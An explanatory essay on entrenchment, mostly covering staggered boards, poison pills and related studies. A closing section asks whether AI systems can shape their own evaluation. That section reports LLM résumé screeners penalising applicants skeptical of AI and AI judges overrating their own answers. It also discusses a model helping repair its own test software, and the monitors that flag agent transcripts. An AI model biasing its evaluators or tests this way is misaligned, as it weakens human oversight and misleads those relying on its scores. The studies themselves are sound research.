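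At the annual meeting on December 3, 2026, shareholders re-elected Musk with 95.6 percent of the votes for and against, and Denholm with 75.6 percent, according to Tesla Mag's *95,6 % pour Elon Musk, 75,6 % pour Robyn Denholm*. JB Straubel, a cofounder, received 93.6 percent. All three will serve three-year terms. Denholm had become chair in 2018 at Musk's request, after a settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission required him to give up the post. The totals include Musk's own votes, but even if he voted his entire 19.8 percent stake for her, she won about two-thirds of the other votes cast.

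The opposition to Denholm was partly about how hard the directors are to replace. In 2025, 54 percent of votes cast supported electing all nine directors every year instead of three. UA.News' *Tesla shareholders vote on re-election of chair Denholm* reports that the board did not put a binding version to shareholders in 2026, and that two firms that advise investors on voting recommended voting against Denholm. Tesla replied that the change needs the support of two-thirds of all outstanding shares. With 3.95 billion shares outstanding in October 2026, that is about 2.6 billion votes, nearly twice the 1.33 billion the proposal received. *Tesla Aktie* (2026) reports that the fund manager Cathie Wood defended Denholm, pointing out that Tesla's revenue had grown almost sixfold since Denholm became chair.

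Denholm also leads the special committee that is negotiating a possible merger with SpaceX. Ehrenpreis still chairs Tesla's compensation committee and the committee that nominates directors, and he joined SpaceX's board in February 2026. Any merger would need a separate shareholder vote.

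## Do staggered boards and poison pills entrench managers?

Directors can protect a chief executive only while they keep their own seats. At a company with scattered shareholders, they are most likely to lose those seats to a hostile bidder, who tries to buy the company over the board's objections and often plans to replace its managers. The best-known American defenses are the poison pill and the staggered board, which together can hold off a bidder for more than a year, even if most shareholders want to sell. Researchers have argued for over two decades about whether these defenses make companies worth less.

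### How a poison pill works

A poison pill lets shareholders buy new shares at a deep discount if anyone acquires more than a set percentage of the company, typically 10 or 15 percent, without the board's approval. The acquirer cannot buy the discounted shares.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $10 each, or $1 billion in total. A bidder reaches 15 percent and triggers the pill. For each of the other 85 million shares, the owner may now buy two new shares for a total of $10. If they all do, the company issues 170 million shares and collects $850 million. It then has 270 million shares and is worth $1.85 billion, or about $6.85 a share. The bidder's 15 million shares are now only 5.6 percent of the company, and their value has dropped from $150 million to about $103 million. The other shareholders have gained the $47 million difference. The bidder also now needs about 120 million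 more shares for a majority, up from 35 million.

The threat has deterred almost everyone. *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian, 2002) reported that no bidder had bought through a pill in the more than fifteen years since companies began using them. A bidder therefore has to get the pill canceled first, and only the board can do that. Delaware judges have struck down pills that only the directors who adopted them could cancel, so a newly elected board can cancel the pill too.

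Directors have wide freedom to keep a pill in place. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that a defense must be a reasonable response to a threat. A Delaware judge applied this test in 1988 to order a company to cancel its pill, but the Supreme Court soon rejected his approach. Bebchuk and colleagues found no such order in the years that followed. The judges reasoned that shareholders who disagreed with the board could elect directors who would cancel the pill.

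### Why a staggered board forces a bidder to win twice

Elections are an effective remedy when shareholders can replace the whole board at once. In June 1995, IBM offered $60 a share in cash for the software company Lotus, more than twice the market price. Lotus's board refused and kept its pill. But Lotus shareholders could replace directors by signing written consents instead of waiting for a meeting, and IBM started collecting signatures. Within a week the board agreed to sell for $64.

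With a staggered board, a bidder usually has to win at two annual meetings to gain a majority. If there are nine directors in three classes, the bidder's candidates can take three seats at the first meeting, but the other six directors can outvote them and keep the pill. The defense works only if shareholders can neither remove directors mid-term without cause nor add new seats and fill them. Bebchuk and colleagues call a board with these protections an "effective" staggered board.

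They calculated how long a bidder would have to wait for control if all shareholders supported the bid and bids were equally likely at any time of year. The last row of the table applies the same assumptions to an arrangement that the law does not allow, in which all directors have guaranteed three-year terms that end together.

| How shareholders can replace the board | Shortest wait | Average wait | Longest wait |
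|---|---|---|---|
| All directors at any time | None | None | None |
| All directors once a year | None | 6 months | 12 months |
| A third of the directors each year | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
| All directors every three years | None | 18 months | 36 months |

The average wait is the same in the last two rows, but Bebchuk and colleagues consider the staggered board a stronger defense. If all the directors' terms ended together, a bidder could make an offer just before the election and win control almost immediately. With a staggered board, the bidder has to wait at least a year, however well timed the offer is.

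Having to win two elections is a separate problem for the bidder. A single election is in effect a vote on his offer, but the first of two cannot complete the sale, so shareholders have to guess what he will offer a year later. He can promise to hold his price, but then he risks overpaying if the company loses value in the meantime. Without that promise, shareholders have less reason to vote for his candidates.

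U.S. Surgical's bid for Circon, a maker of medical devices, shows how delaying a takeover can cost shareholders money. In August 1996, U.S. Surgical offered $18 a share, almost 70 percent above the market price, and Circon responded by adopting a pill. U.S. Surgical won two board seats in October 1997 and would almost certainly have won control a year later. But in June 1998 it agreed to sell itself to Tyco, which had a policy against hostile takeovers, and withdrew the bid. Circon's board sold the company to another buyer that September for about $15 a share, 17 percent less than the original offer.

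### Airgas

The most important court test of the two defenses began in February 2010, when Air Products, a producer of industrial gases, offered $60 a share for Airgas, which sells gas in cylinders. Airgas had a poison pill with a 15 percent threshold and a staggered board of nine directors in three classes. The ruling that ended the dispute, *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc.* (Chandler, 2011), describes what followed.

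At Airgas's annual meeting in September 2010, shareholders elected all three of Air Products' candidates. Peter McCausland, Airgas's founder and chief executive, was one of the directors who lost their seats. Eight days later, the board created a tenth seat and gave it to him.

Shareholders also approved a bylaw that moved the next annual meeting up to January 2011, which would have cut the time between Air Products' two elections to four months. Chandler, then head of the Court of Chancery, upheld the bylaw on October 8, but the Delaware Supreme Court struck it down on November 23. The justices reasoned that shortening the directors' three-year terms amounted to removing them without cause and without the supermajority vote that Airgas's charter required (Brady, 2010, *Delaware Supreme Court Rules in Favor of Airgas on Annual Meeting Bylaw*). The bylaw had won a majority of the votes cast,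 but the court noted that this was only 45.8 percent of the shares entitled to vote.

Air Products raised its offer to $70 and asked Chandler to order Airgas to cancel the pill. In February 2011 he refused. He thought shareholders already had all the information they needed and the pill had served its purpose. But he considered himself bound by Delaware Supreme Court decisions that let a board block an offer it reasonably believes is too low, even if shareholders want to accept it. In 2002, Bebchuk and colleagues had proposed that a board should have to give up its pill after losing one election over a bid. Under that rule, Airgas's board would have had to give up its pill, because it had already lost such an election.

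It is less clear that the board was protecting McCausland. Most of the directors were independent, three banks had advised them that the offer was too low, and they thought Airgas would be worth at least $78 a share in a sale. The three directors elected on Air Products' ticket came to agree, and one told the board, "We have to protect the pill." Directors who wanted only to save the chief executive's job would have had trouble persuading the bidder's nominees.

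### What the defenses do to hostile bids

Bebchuk and colleagues examined every hostile bid for an American company between 1996 and 2000 and found that no bidder took control of an effective staggered board by winning elections. They estimated that having such a board raised the average target's chance of staying independent from 34 percent to 61 percent. It lowered the first bidder's chance of success from 34 percent to 14 percent and the chance of a sale to someone else from 32 percent to 25 percent. The takeover lawyers they surveyed guessed, on average, that an effective staggered board would raise the chance of staying independent by only 5 percentage points.

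Shareholders of targets that stayed independent did much worse than if they had accepted the bid. When targets with staggered boards were sold, any increase in price was too small to make up for this loss. Bebchuk and colleagues estimated that staggered boards reduced target shareholders' returns by 8 to 10 percent overall.

That estimate applies only to companies that received a hostile bid, so it doesn't measure any benefits at other companies, such as a better price in a friendly sale or more freedom to plan ahead. Gordon replied in *Takeover defenses work. is that such a bad thing?* that nobody should be shocked that takeover defenses work. He also argued that without a staggered board, a company's bargaining power would depend on how soon its next annual meeting was.

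*Settling the Staggered Board Debate*, by Amihud, Schmid and Solomon, reports that Bates, Becher and Lemmon (2008) found smaller effects. Hostile bids had similar effects on the value of targets with and without staggered boards. When the target had a staggered board, the bidder's shares did 2.7 percent worse on the announcement, which suggests that these targets bargained harder. Bates and colleagues estimated that ending the deterrent effect of staggered boards would raise the value of the companies that have them by only 1.1 percent.

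### Do staggered boards make companies worth less?

#### The first estimates

Early researchers often counted takeover defenses and compared the total with a company's value. The G-Index of Gompers, Ishii and Metrick counts provisions that shift power from shareholders to managers. They found lower returns for shareholders at companies with more of these provisions. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2009) reduced the list to six for their entrenchment index, or E-Index. A company gets one point for each of these:

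- a staggered board
- a poison pill
- golden parachutes, which are large payments to executives if someone takes over the company
- limits on shareholders' power to change the bylaws
- a supermajority requirement for mergers
- a supermajority requirement for changes to the charter

Companies with higher scores had a lower Tobin's Q. But the index gives equal weight to provisions that work very differently. A golden parachute, for example, makes a takeover more expensive but can also make the chief executive more willing to accept one. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell acknowledged that their results did not show that the provisions caused the lower values.

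Bebchuk and Cohen (2005) looked at staggered boards separately and found that they reduced Q by about 17 percent. The effect was statistically significant when the company's charter required the staggered board, but not when the requirement was in the bylaws, which shareholders can change on their own. This fits the entrenchment explanation, because a staggered board that shareholders can abolish should give directors little protection.

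However, the size of the estimate is a reason to doubt it. If staggered boards did harm mainly by blocking takeovers, the loss should be closer to Bates and colleagues' figure of 1.1 percent. The 17 percent difference probably reflects other weaknesses of the companies that had staggered boards.

#### Following companies over time

In *Staggered boards and long-term firm value, revisited*, Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2017) examined how a company's value changed after it adopted or dropped a staggered board. They found no sign that staggered boards were harmful. Companies that innovated heavily or depended on close relationships with customers, employees or partners were worth more after adopting one.

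They explain this by what they call bonding. Suppose a supplier could spend $50 million on a plant that would serve only one customer. The plant will bring in $70 million if the customer keeps its current strategy, and nothing if a new owner changes it. If there is a 40 percent chance of such a takeover, the supplier expects to receive $42 million and won't build the plant. If a staggered board cuts the chance to 20 percent, the supplier expects $56 million and will build it, which can benefit both companies.

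CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* uses a sample from 1978 to 2015. It matches each company that changed its board type with a similar company that started with the same type and kept it. It also tests whether staggered boards help by protecting managers from impatient investors. If so, the benefit should have been larger at companies with more short-term institutional shareholders, but it was not.

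Matching cannot rule out that directors adopt a staggered board when they privately know a promising product is coming. Even if the bonding explanation is right, the stability that reassures a supplier can also protect a chief executive who has promised too much or chosen the wrong strategy.

#### The Airgas rulings as a natural experiment

The first ruling on Airgas's bylaw weakened staggered boards across Delaware by letting shareholders move the annual meeting to January, which shortened the wait between two elections. The second ruling, about six weeks later, strengthened them again by taking this power away. The rulings mattered most for companies that met late in the year. Under the first ruling, a company that met in September could hold its next meeting four months later, while one that met in February would still have to wait eleven.

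In *Staggered Boards and the Wealth of Shareholders*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang found share-price changes consistent with the affected companies gaining value after the first ruling and losing it after the second. The effects were strongest at companies that were small, doing badly or in industries with many takeovers, where a threat to replace the managers should matter most. Cohen and Wang published a later version of the study in 2013.

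Amihud and Stoyanov (2016) objected that the results were no longer statistically significant after they removed a few very small companies, left out some extreme returns or grouped industries more broadly. Cohen and Wang, in *Reexamining Staggered Boards and Shareholder Value*, replied that these exclusions happened to remove extreme returns mostly from one end of the distribution. When Cohen and Wang removed extremes equally from both ends, the results were significant again. The results were also significant when they dropped every company worth less than $500 million, and when they raised that cutoff to $1 billion.

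Cohen and Wang report that their estimates mostly kept the same sign even with their critics' changes. The study is therefore some evidence that investors thought staggered boards were harmful on average. But it rests on only two rulings, and investors could have been wrong. The rulings also changed only how quickly shareholders could replace a staggered board, so the results are weak evidence about the total effect of having one.

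#### Accounting for other differences

Amihud, Schmid and Solomon repeated the earlier tests with data on up to 2,961 companies from 1990 to 2013. Companies with weak sales growth, low profit margins and poor past share returns were more likely to have a staggered board, which may explain the lower values in the first estimates.

The table gives their estimates of how much lower Q was at companies with a staggered board. The second row adds ten characteristics that Bebchuk and Cohen did not use, including sales growth and profit margin. The last column also accounts for the other five provisions in the E-Index.

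| Characteristics included | Without the other provisions | With the other provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Those used by Bebchuk and Cohen | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Ten more | 1.5% | 0.0% |

Only the 2.3 percent estimate is statistically significant. Amihud and colleagues conclude that staggered boards have no significant effect on value on average. They suggest that the E-Index provisions are more a symptom of bad management than a cause of low value.

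This does not prove that the effect is zero. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 1.5 percent estimate runs from a loss of about 3.5 percent to a gain of about 0.5 percent. Even the estimate of zero has a margin of error of roughly 2 percent, or $200 million for a company worth $10 billion. Controlling for the additional characteristics could also hide some real harm. If a staggered board makes managers careless about costs, comparing companies with the same profit margin will leave out that harm.

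Amihud and colleagues also repeated Cremers and colleagues' analysis, which compared each company with itself over time. At first they too found that staggered boards went with higher values. But the method assumes that a company's unmeasured characteristics stay the same, which is unlikely over more than twenty years. When they split the sample into two shorter periods, the effect was not significant in either. Fewer companies also changed their boards within each shorter period, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

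#### Massachusetts

Cremers and colleagues also studied the 1990 law that imposed staggered boards in Massachusetts. They compared Massachusetts companies with companies elsewhere that were of similar size, in the same industry, and had the same kind of board before the law. The Massachusetts companies gained more value after the law, which agrees with Daines and colleagues' result.

The two natural experiments therefore give opposite results. One possible reason is that the Airgas studies measure how investors reacted to the news, while the Massachusetts studies follow company values for years. The small Massachusetts firms may also have benefited more from a stable board than the weak performers whose share prices reacted most to the Airgas rulings. Finally, something other than staggered boards may have helped Massachusetts companies in the 1990s.

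Together, these studies do not support Bebchuk and Cohen's original estimate of large losses, and they support gains only at certain kinds of company. An average effect close to zero does not rule out substantial entrenchment, because losses at companies with bad managers may cancel out gains at companies with good ones. Fisman and colleagues' findings on dismissals suggest that protection from shareholders is more dangerous when the board also depends on the chief executive, so that dependence may help distinguish the two kinds of company.

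### State laws and the "quiet life"

Researchers also study entrenchment by looking at what managers do when takeovers become harder. Thirty states passed business combination laws between 1985 and 1991. These laws typically stop a bidder who has acquired a large stake from merging with the company or buying its assets for three to five years, unless the board approved beforehand. This made hostile takeovers hard to finance, because many bidders in the 1980s borrowed heavily and planned to repay the debt by selling parts of the company.

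Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to study individual factories. A state's law covers companies incorporated there, wherever their factories are. Delaware passed its law in 1988, for example, so they could compare two New York factories, one owned by a company incorporated in Delaware and the other by a company incorporated in California. Both factories faced the same local economy, but only the Delaware company gained protection from takeovers.

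After the laws passed, wages at protected companies rose by about 1 percent for production workers and 4 percent for white-collar workers. The companies closed fewer old factories but opened fewer new ones, so their overall size hardly changed. Productivity fell, and return on capital dropped by nearly 1 percent.

Bertrand and Mullainathan think that protected managers preferred a quiet life. These managers avoided closing and opening factories, and may have paid higher wages to avoid conflict with their workers. This does not look like the behavior of managers who want to build empires or, as in Shleifer and Vishny's model, keep investing to make themselves hard to replace. Workers gained from the higher wages, but productivity fell, which suggests that the laws did more than move money from shareholders to employees.

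The main doubt is whether these laws caused the changes in managers' behavior. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, argue that a law's effect depends on the other laws, court rulings and company defenses already in place. Delaware's highest court, for instance, had upheld the poison pill in 1985, so Delaware companies already had a strong defense when the state passed its business combination law three years later. Many states also passed several kinds of antitakeover law around the same time, including Arizona, which passed three in 1987.

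Karpoff and Wittry also point out that some companies lobbied for the laws that protected them, so for those companies the law was not an outside event. Bertrand and Mullainathan themselves report that executives at Greyhound practically wrote Arizona's law and that the insurer Aetna promoted Connecticut's. Comparing factories in the same state does not solve this problem, because the companies that own them may still differ. These objections make it uncertain how much of the change was due to the laws, but they do not offer an obvious alternative explanation for why companies would close fewer factories and also open fewer.

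### How common are these defenses today?

Staggered boards used to be common at large American companies. In 1998, 58 percent of companies in one large sample had them, according to Bebchuk and colleagues. Most had adopted them before 1990, when court rulings on the pill had not yet made them so powerful. Shareholders who voted for a staggered board in the 1980s may therefore have agreed to a much weaker defense than the one they ended up with. This argument is weaker for newer companies. The share of companies going public with a staggered board rose from 34 percent in 1990 to more than 70 percent in 2001, and their investors could pay less for the shares if they disliked the arrangement.

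Large companies have since moved away from staggered boards under pressure from institutional investors. Between 2011 and 2014, Bebchuk's Shareholder Rights Project at Harvard Law School helped investors submit proposals to end them at 129 companies. Amihud and colleagues report that 121 of these companies ended their staggered boards. *The Classified Board Duels* (2017), a memo from the law firm Wachtell Lipton, gives the number as 102. Its lead author, Martin Lipton, invented the poison pill, and the firm defended Airgas.

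Cremers and Sepe estimated that the companies that gave up staggered boards because of the project lost between $90 billion and $149 billion in value. Bebchuk and Cohen replied that values had not fallen at companies that dropped theirs without the project's involvement. The companies in the two groups may have differed in other ways, so neither comparison settles whether dropping a staggered board lowers a company's value.

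By 2026, staggered boards had become uncommon among the largest American companies, with Tesla a prominent exception, but many smaller and recently listed companies still had them. Most large companies also no longer keep a poison pill in force. Because a board can adopt a pill after a bid arrives, as Circon's did, a company without one may still be well protected, and a company that adopts one in advance may gain little extra protection. In *The Insignificance of Clear-Day Poison Pills* (2016), Catan studied pills that boards adopted when no bid was in sight. Amihud and colleagues cite his finding that companies tended to adopt these pills after performing badly, so a company's low value may have preceded its pill. How quickly shareholders can replace the directors is usually a better guide to a company's defenses than whether it has a pill today.

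## Could an AI system shape who evaluates it and what they see?

A chief executive can influence the directors who evaluate him because he helps choose them and supplies most of what they know about the company. No AI system has a formal say in who evaluates it or what its evaluators see. But organizations now use AI systems to screen job applicants, repair testing software and grade other systems' work, and these tasks can affect both.

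An AI system is embedded in an organization when employees rely on it in their ordinary work and it can use the organization's files and software. Several groups evaluate such a system. Users judge it whenever they accept or redo its work. Managers decide whether to keep paying for it and how much to let it do. The developer's testers examine each version before release, and outside auditors may check the testers' conclusions.

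Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Claude Opus 4.6, shows how many people can be involved in evaluating a model. Three teams tested the model for dangerous capabilities and wrote a report, which a separate team inside the company criticized. The officer responsible for Anthropic's safety policy and the chief executive then decided which safeguards the release needed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the firm Apollo Research also tested the model. None of these people owed their jobs to the model, whereas a co-opted director may feel he owes his seat to the chief executive. To have comparable influence, the model would have to affect who gets such jobs or how the tests work.

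### Do AI screeners favor applicants who trust AI?

In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models that screen résumés prefer applicants who trust AI. They began with 2,484 real résumés and kept the 566 that had a suitable self-introduction and did not mention AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rewrote each introduction in four ways without changing the facts. In the trusting version, the applicant expressed confidence in AI and favored more automation. In the skeptical version, the applicant knew AI well but wanted people to check its output and make the final decisions. In the neutral version, the applicant treated AI as a practical tool. The fourth version did not mention AI.

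Seven models compared two versions of the same résumé at a time, in both orders so that position would not matter. The score for each pair of versions is

(wins − losses) / number of comparisons.

A score of 80 percent with no ties means one version won 90 percent of the time. In the table, a positive score favors the version named first.

| Screening model | Trusting v. neutral | Trusting v. skeptical | No mention of AI v. skeptical | Trusting v. skeptical, different people |
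|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.2% | 50.7% | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 80.7% | 12.9% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.7% | 54.6% | 54.2% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −34.5% | 55.7% | 58.3% | 2.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.8% | 42.0% | 6.2% | 19.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −2.4% | 45.2% | 61.8% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 15.9% | 52.7% | 21.2% | 3.6% |

When the résumés were otherwise identical, all seven models preferred every other version to the skeptical one. They rewarded enthusiasm much less consistently, and Gemini 3 Flash clearly preferred the neutral version to the trusting one. The models often justified their choices by calling the less skeptical applicant more "efficient" or "strategic".

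Some of this could be a reasonable judgment about skills, since an employer may want people who are comfortable with new tools, and Mao and colleagues accept that such a preference is not always unfair. But GPT-4o showed similar preferences across 24 job categories, including chefs and fitness workers, who hardly need to know about AI.

The last column of the table comes from a more realistic test, in which the models compared two different people in the same line of work. They compared each pair twice, with the two people's attitudes toward AI swapped the second time. If a model chose the same person both times, attitude had made no difference and the result was a tie. Many pairs tied because differences in qualifications outweighed a few sentences about AI.

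GPT-4o's score of 5.7 percent in this test means a trusting applicant would beat a skeptical one in about 53 percent of contests. If the same bias affected three successive rounds, a pool that began evenly divided would end up about 59 percent trusting. Over many years that could change who works at a company, but many skeptics would remain.

Telling the screener to ignore attitudes did not solve the problem. With that instruction, GPT-4o nearly stopped preferring trusting applicants to those who did not mention AI, but its preference for applicants who did not mention AI over skeptical ones rose from 12.9 to 81.6 percent. Mao and colleagues also had it score skills, impact and professionalism separately and record the applicant's attitude in a field that did not count. This too reduced the advantage of mentioning AI but left a large penalty for skepticism. They suggest that a wish to check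 AI's work may show a useful skill as well as an attitude, which makes the two hard to separate.

### What simulated boards did without skeptics

Mao and colleagues then simulated boards on which all five directors had the same attitude to AI and decided by majority vote. The boards considered 77 short proposals, 37 of which contained a fatal flaw, such as a breach of regulations, contradictory figures or unlimited permission for unsafe actions. About half the proposals would have transferred executive decisions to AI agents, and the rest concerned ordinary operations. Each board saw every proposal twice, once labeled as the work of an AI system and once as the work of a person.

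The table shows the percentage of proposals each board approved.

| Directors' attitude to AI | Sound proposals | All flawed proposals | Flawed proposals to give AI authority | Other flawed proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 97.5% | 86.5% | 100% | 72.2% |
| Neutral | 100% | 77.0% | 94.7% | 58.3% |
| No mention of AI | 97.5% | 51.4% | 55.3% | 47.2% |
| Skeptical | 97.5% | 14.9% | 13.2% | 16.7% |

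The skeptical board approved sound proposals about as often as the others did, so its caution had almost no downside. The neutral board was nearly as careless as the trusting one, which suggests that losing skeptics would do more harm than gaining enthusiasts. This makes the screening results more worrying, because the models penalized skepticism much more consistently than they rewarded trust. Labeling a proposal as an AI system's work made no difference to the trusting board and made the skeptical board somewhat more cautious.

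However, these boards differ greatly from real ones. GPT-4o wrote the proposals, checked them, supplied the analysis that every board read and played all the directors. Skeptical directors were told that human oversight was "non-negotiable", and trusting directors were told that human judgment was often slow, inconsistent or biased, so they were almost bound to disagree about giving AI more authority. The gap on ordinary proposals is more informative, because the trusting directors were not told to overlook bad arithmetic.

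Real boards are also mixed. A single director who notices that the figures don't add up can show the others, and directors don't need to believe in human oversight to see the mistake. The screening bias is too small to produce boards as uniform as the simulated ones, and most people a company hires will never oversee its AI systems.

The applicants in this study trusted AI in general, unlike friendly directors, who are loyal to a particular chief executive. A manager who is enthusiastic about AI may be the first to replace the current system with a competitor's. Even a strong hiring bias would therefore do more to entrench the use of AI than to protect any one system.

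### When a model helps to repair its own tests

A model could influence its evaluation more directly through the software that sets its test questions, records its answers and calculates its scores. Anthropic disclosed that its engineers had used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug this software for the model's own evaluation, analyze the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, could use such work to influence the tests meant to measure its capabilities. It also warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

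Anthropic did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6. It argued that its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous and coherent goals of its own, and reported finding no evidence of such goals in this one. It also said it was monitoring the risk and developing ways to reduce it.

The argument from lack of evidence is partly circular, because a clean result would be less reassuring if the model had helped repair the software that tested it for bad goals. But Anthropic also had other evidence, including employees' reports from using the model, attempts to study its internal workings, and outside testers' results. A model would have to be very capable to distort all of these in the same direction.

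A model could also distort its own test results without having a hidden goal. Suppose a safety test flags 50 of the model's 1,000 answers as harmful, but 20 of those are harmless and the test missed 20 others that are harmful. Engineers ask the model to check the flagged answers, and it correctly removes the 20 false alarms. Nobody checks for missed answers, so the test now shows 30 harmful answers when the true number is still 50. A human engineer who checked only the flagged answers would make the same mistake, but the test would not be measuring his own behavior.

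Models can also often distinguish tests from real use, so even testing software that works perfectly may not show testers how a system behaves once deployed.

As models outgrow the tests, developers depend more on the opinions of people who use the models. Anthropic had set test scores above which a model might be able to do all the work of a junior researcher, and Opus 4.6 exceeded most of them. The company therefore relied largely on employees' impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could do this work with the supporting software available then or soon, though some thought it could if that software were powerful enough.

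METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough and their framing could have affected the answers. Its own earlier research had found that people have trouble judging such things accurately. These are weaknesses in the evidence whether or not the model influenced it.

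### Ratings and reviews by AI

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research its Claude models do. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had reached AL4 for 26 percent of the work by August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and had not reached AL5 in any area.

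Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

It is unclear which way an error would go. A model that overrated its own family's contribution would raise the index, but a higher figure might lead regulators or the company to impose tighter controls. A steady bias would affect the level more than the trend, so it could not easily explain a rise from less than 1 percent to 26 percent in six months. A change in the rating model or in what employees wrote down could affect the trend.

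AI systems at Anthropic also generate far more activity than people can read. In August, about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system reviewed activity afterward. Mint reports that it flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and that about 50 of the most serious cases reached people.

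Business Today reports that the system flagged one or two transcripts in every 1,000. Together, these figures imply that it reviewed between 50 million and 100 million transcripts a week, and escalated one to human reviewers for every one or two million. The reviewers are somewhat like directors who rely on management to tell them which problems matter. They can judge the 50 cases well and still know little about the rest, unless they also read a random sample. The numbers do not show that the filter is biased, and no company could have people read 50 million transcripts a week.

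Outside auditors may also be unable to publish the evidence behind their conclusions. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to AP (2026), the evaluators concluded that the company was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster.

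METR could still share its main conclusions freely, disclose that there were redactions, and describe the important ones. It also noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts would especially want to see evidence like that. The influence here came from the company's managers, not its models. A developer that wants to keep selling a system has its own reasons to control what outsiders learn about it, whatever the system does.

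### AI judges that favor their own answers

Developers often use an AI model to grade other models' answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. The grading model may also be grading its own answers, and several groups of researchers have found that models tend to score their own answers too high.

A model's bias toward its own answers is hard to measure. Early studies compared how often model judges chose their own answers, but a strong model's answers may deserve to win every comparison with a weak model's. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticizes these studies for not separating bias from real differences in quality.

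Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by using tasks that a computer program can check. Some had simple requirements, such as writing an answer without commas. Others asked for computer code that had to pass a set of tests. Twelve models decided whether each answer met each requirement, and the researchers looked only at requirements that the answer had failed. Their measure of self-preference is

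share of its own failures that the judge wrongly passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passes.

A judge that wrongly passes 15 percent of its own failures and 10 percent of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. The ratio is 1 when the two rates are equal.

For computer code, eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. OpenAI's GPT-5 had by far the highest, at about 20, although 97 percent of its verdicts were correct. It hardly ever passed faulty code from unrelated models, so even a modest number of mistakes about its own code produced a very high ratio. The results were weaker for the simple writing requirements, where eleven judges had ratios above 1 but only two had ratios too high to put down to chance.

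Shared blind spots could explain part of this bias. If GPT-5 misunderstands a programming problem, it will write the wrong code and may then accept that code as a judge because it misunderstands the problem again. Pombal and colleagues still found the bias after accounting for task difficulty, but that adjustment would not remove the effect of errors peculiar to one model.

They also tested the judges on HealthBench, which has 5,000 medical conversations and criteria that are often a matter of opinion, such as whether the tone is appropriate. Since no program can check these, they used the majority verdict of five judges as the standard. Self-preference changed some models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4. Six of the twelve judges were clearly more lenient toward their own answers, but four were clearly stricter. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was about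 30 percent less likely to wrongly pass its own failures than those of unrelated models.

An AI system that overrates itself by even a few points could stay in use when it should be replaced. Suppose a hospital's current system deserves a score of 60 and a competitor's deserves 62. If the hospital uses its current system as the judge and that system overrates itself by 4 points, it will win by 64 to 62. The hospital will keep the worse system, and its managers will think they ran a fair comparison. This would be entrenchment in the ordinary sense, because the hospital would do better to switch.

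The bias would probably be less of an obstacle to an upgrade from the same developer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that judges favored answers from other models in their family about as much as their own. A new version would therefore share most of the old one's advantage over a competitor's product. The preference could also affect training. Pombal and colleagues warn that if a developer uses a model's ratings to improve it or its successors, the new models may earn higher ratings from the judge without getting better at the task.

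*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that all the models it tested as judges of image captions also favored their own to some degree, although the preference was fairly weak in GPT-4o. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a perfect score to one of its own captions that most other judges rated below the average score they gave.

Self-preference appeared even where a program could determine the right answer, so clearer criteria do not remove it. In Pombal and colleagues' tests with simple writing requirements, a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, and was at least as accurate as the individual judges. Judges showed considerably more self-preference when asked to pick the better of two answers than when asked to check each answer against a list.

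### Influence without intent

An AI system deliberately influences its evaluation if it acts a certain way because of how that will affect the evaluation. One sign would be behavior that changes with the consequences for the system. A résumé screener might penalize applicants who are skeptical of AI more heavily when it is told that the person hired will decide whether to keep it. A model that grades answers might score its own more generously when a low score would lead to its replacement.

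None of the studies of screening and judging found this. Mao and colleagues' screeners compared applicants for ordinary jobs, and their choices had no effect on the model's future. They may have learned a common association between enthusiasm for technology and success at work. The penalty would then come from the models' training text or later training, and a model would apply it whether or not it benefited.

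The medical study offers better evidence about intent, because the researchers compared judges that knew which model had written each answer with judges that did not. Judges trying to help themselves should have shown more bias when they could see the names, but the bias was about 8 percent smaller. The researchers attribute the bias to an affinity for a certain kind of answer rather than to judges recognizing their own work, so hiding the names is not much of a safeguard.

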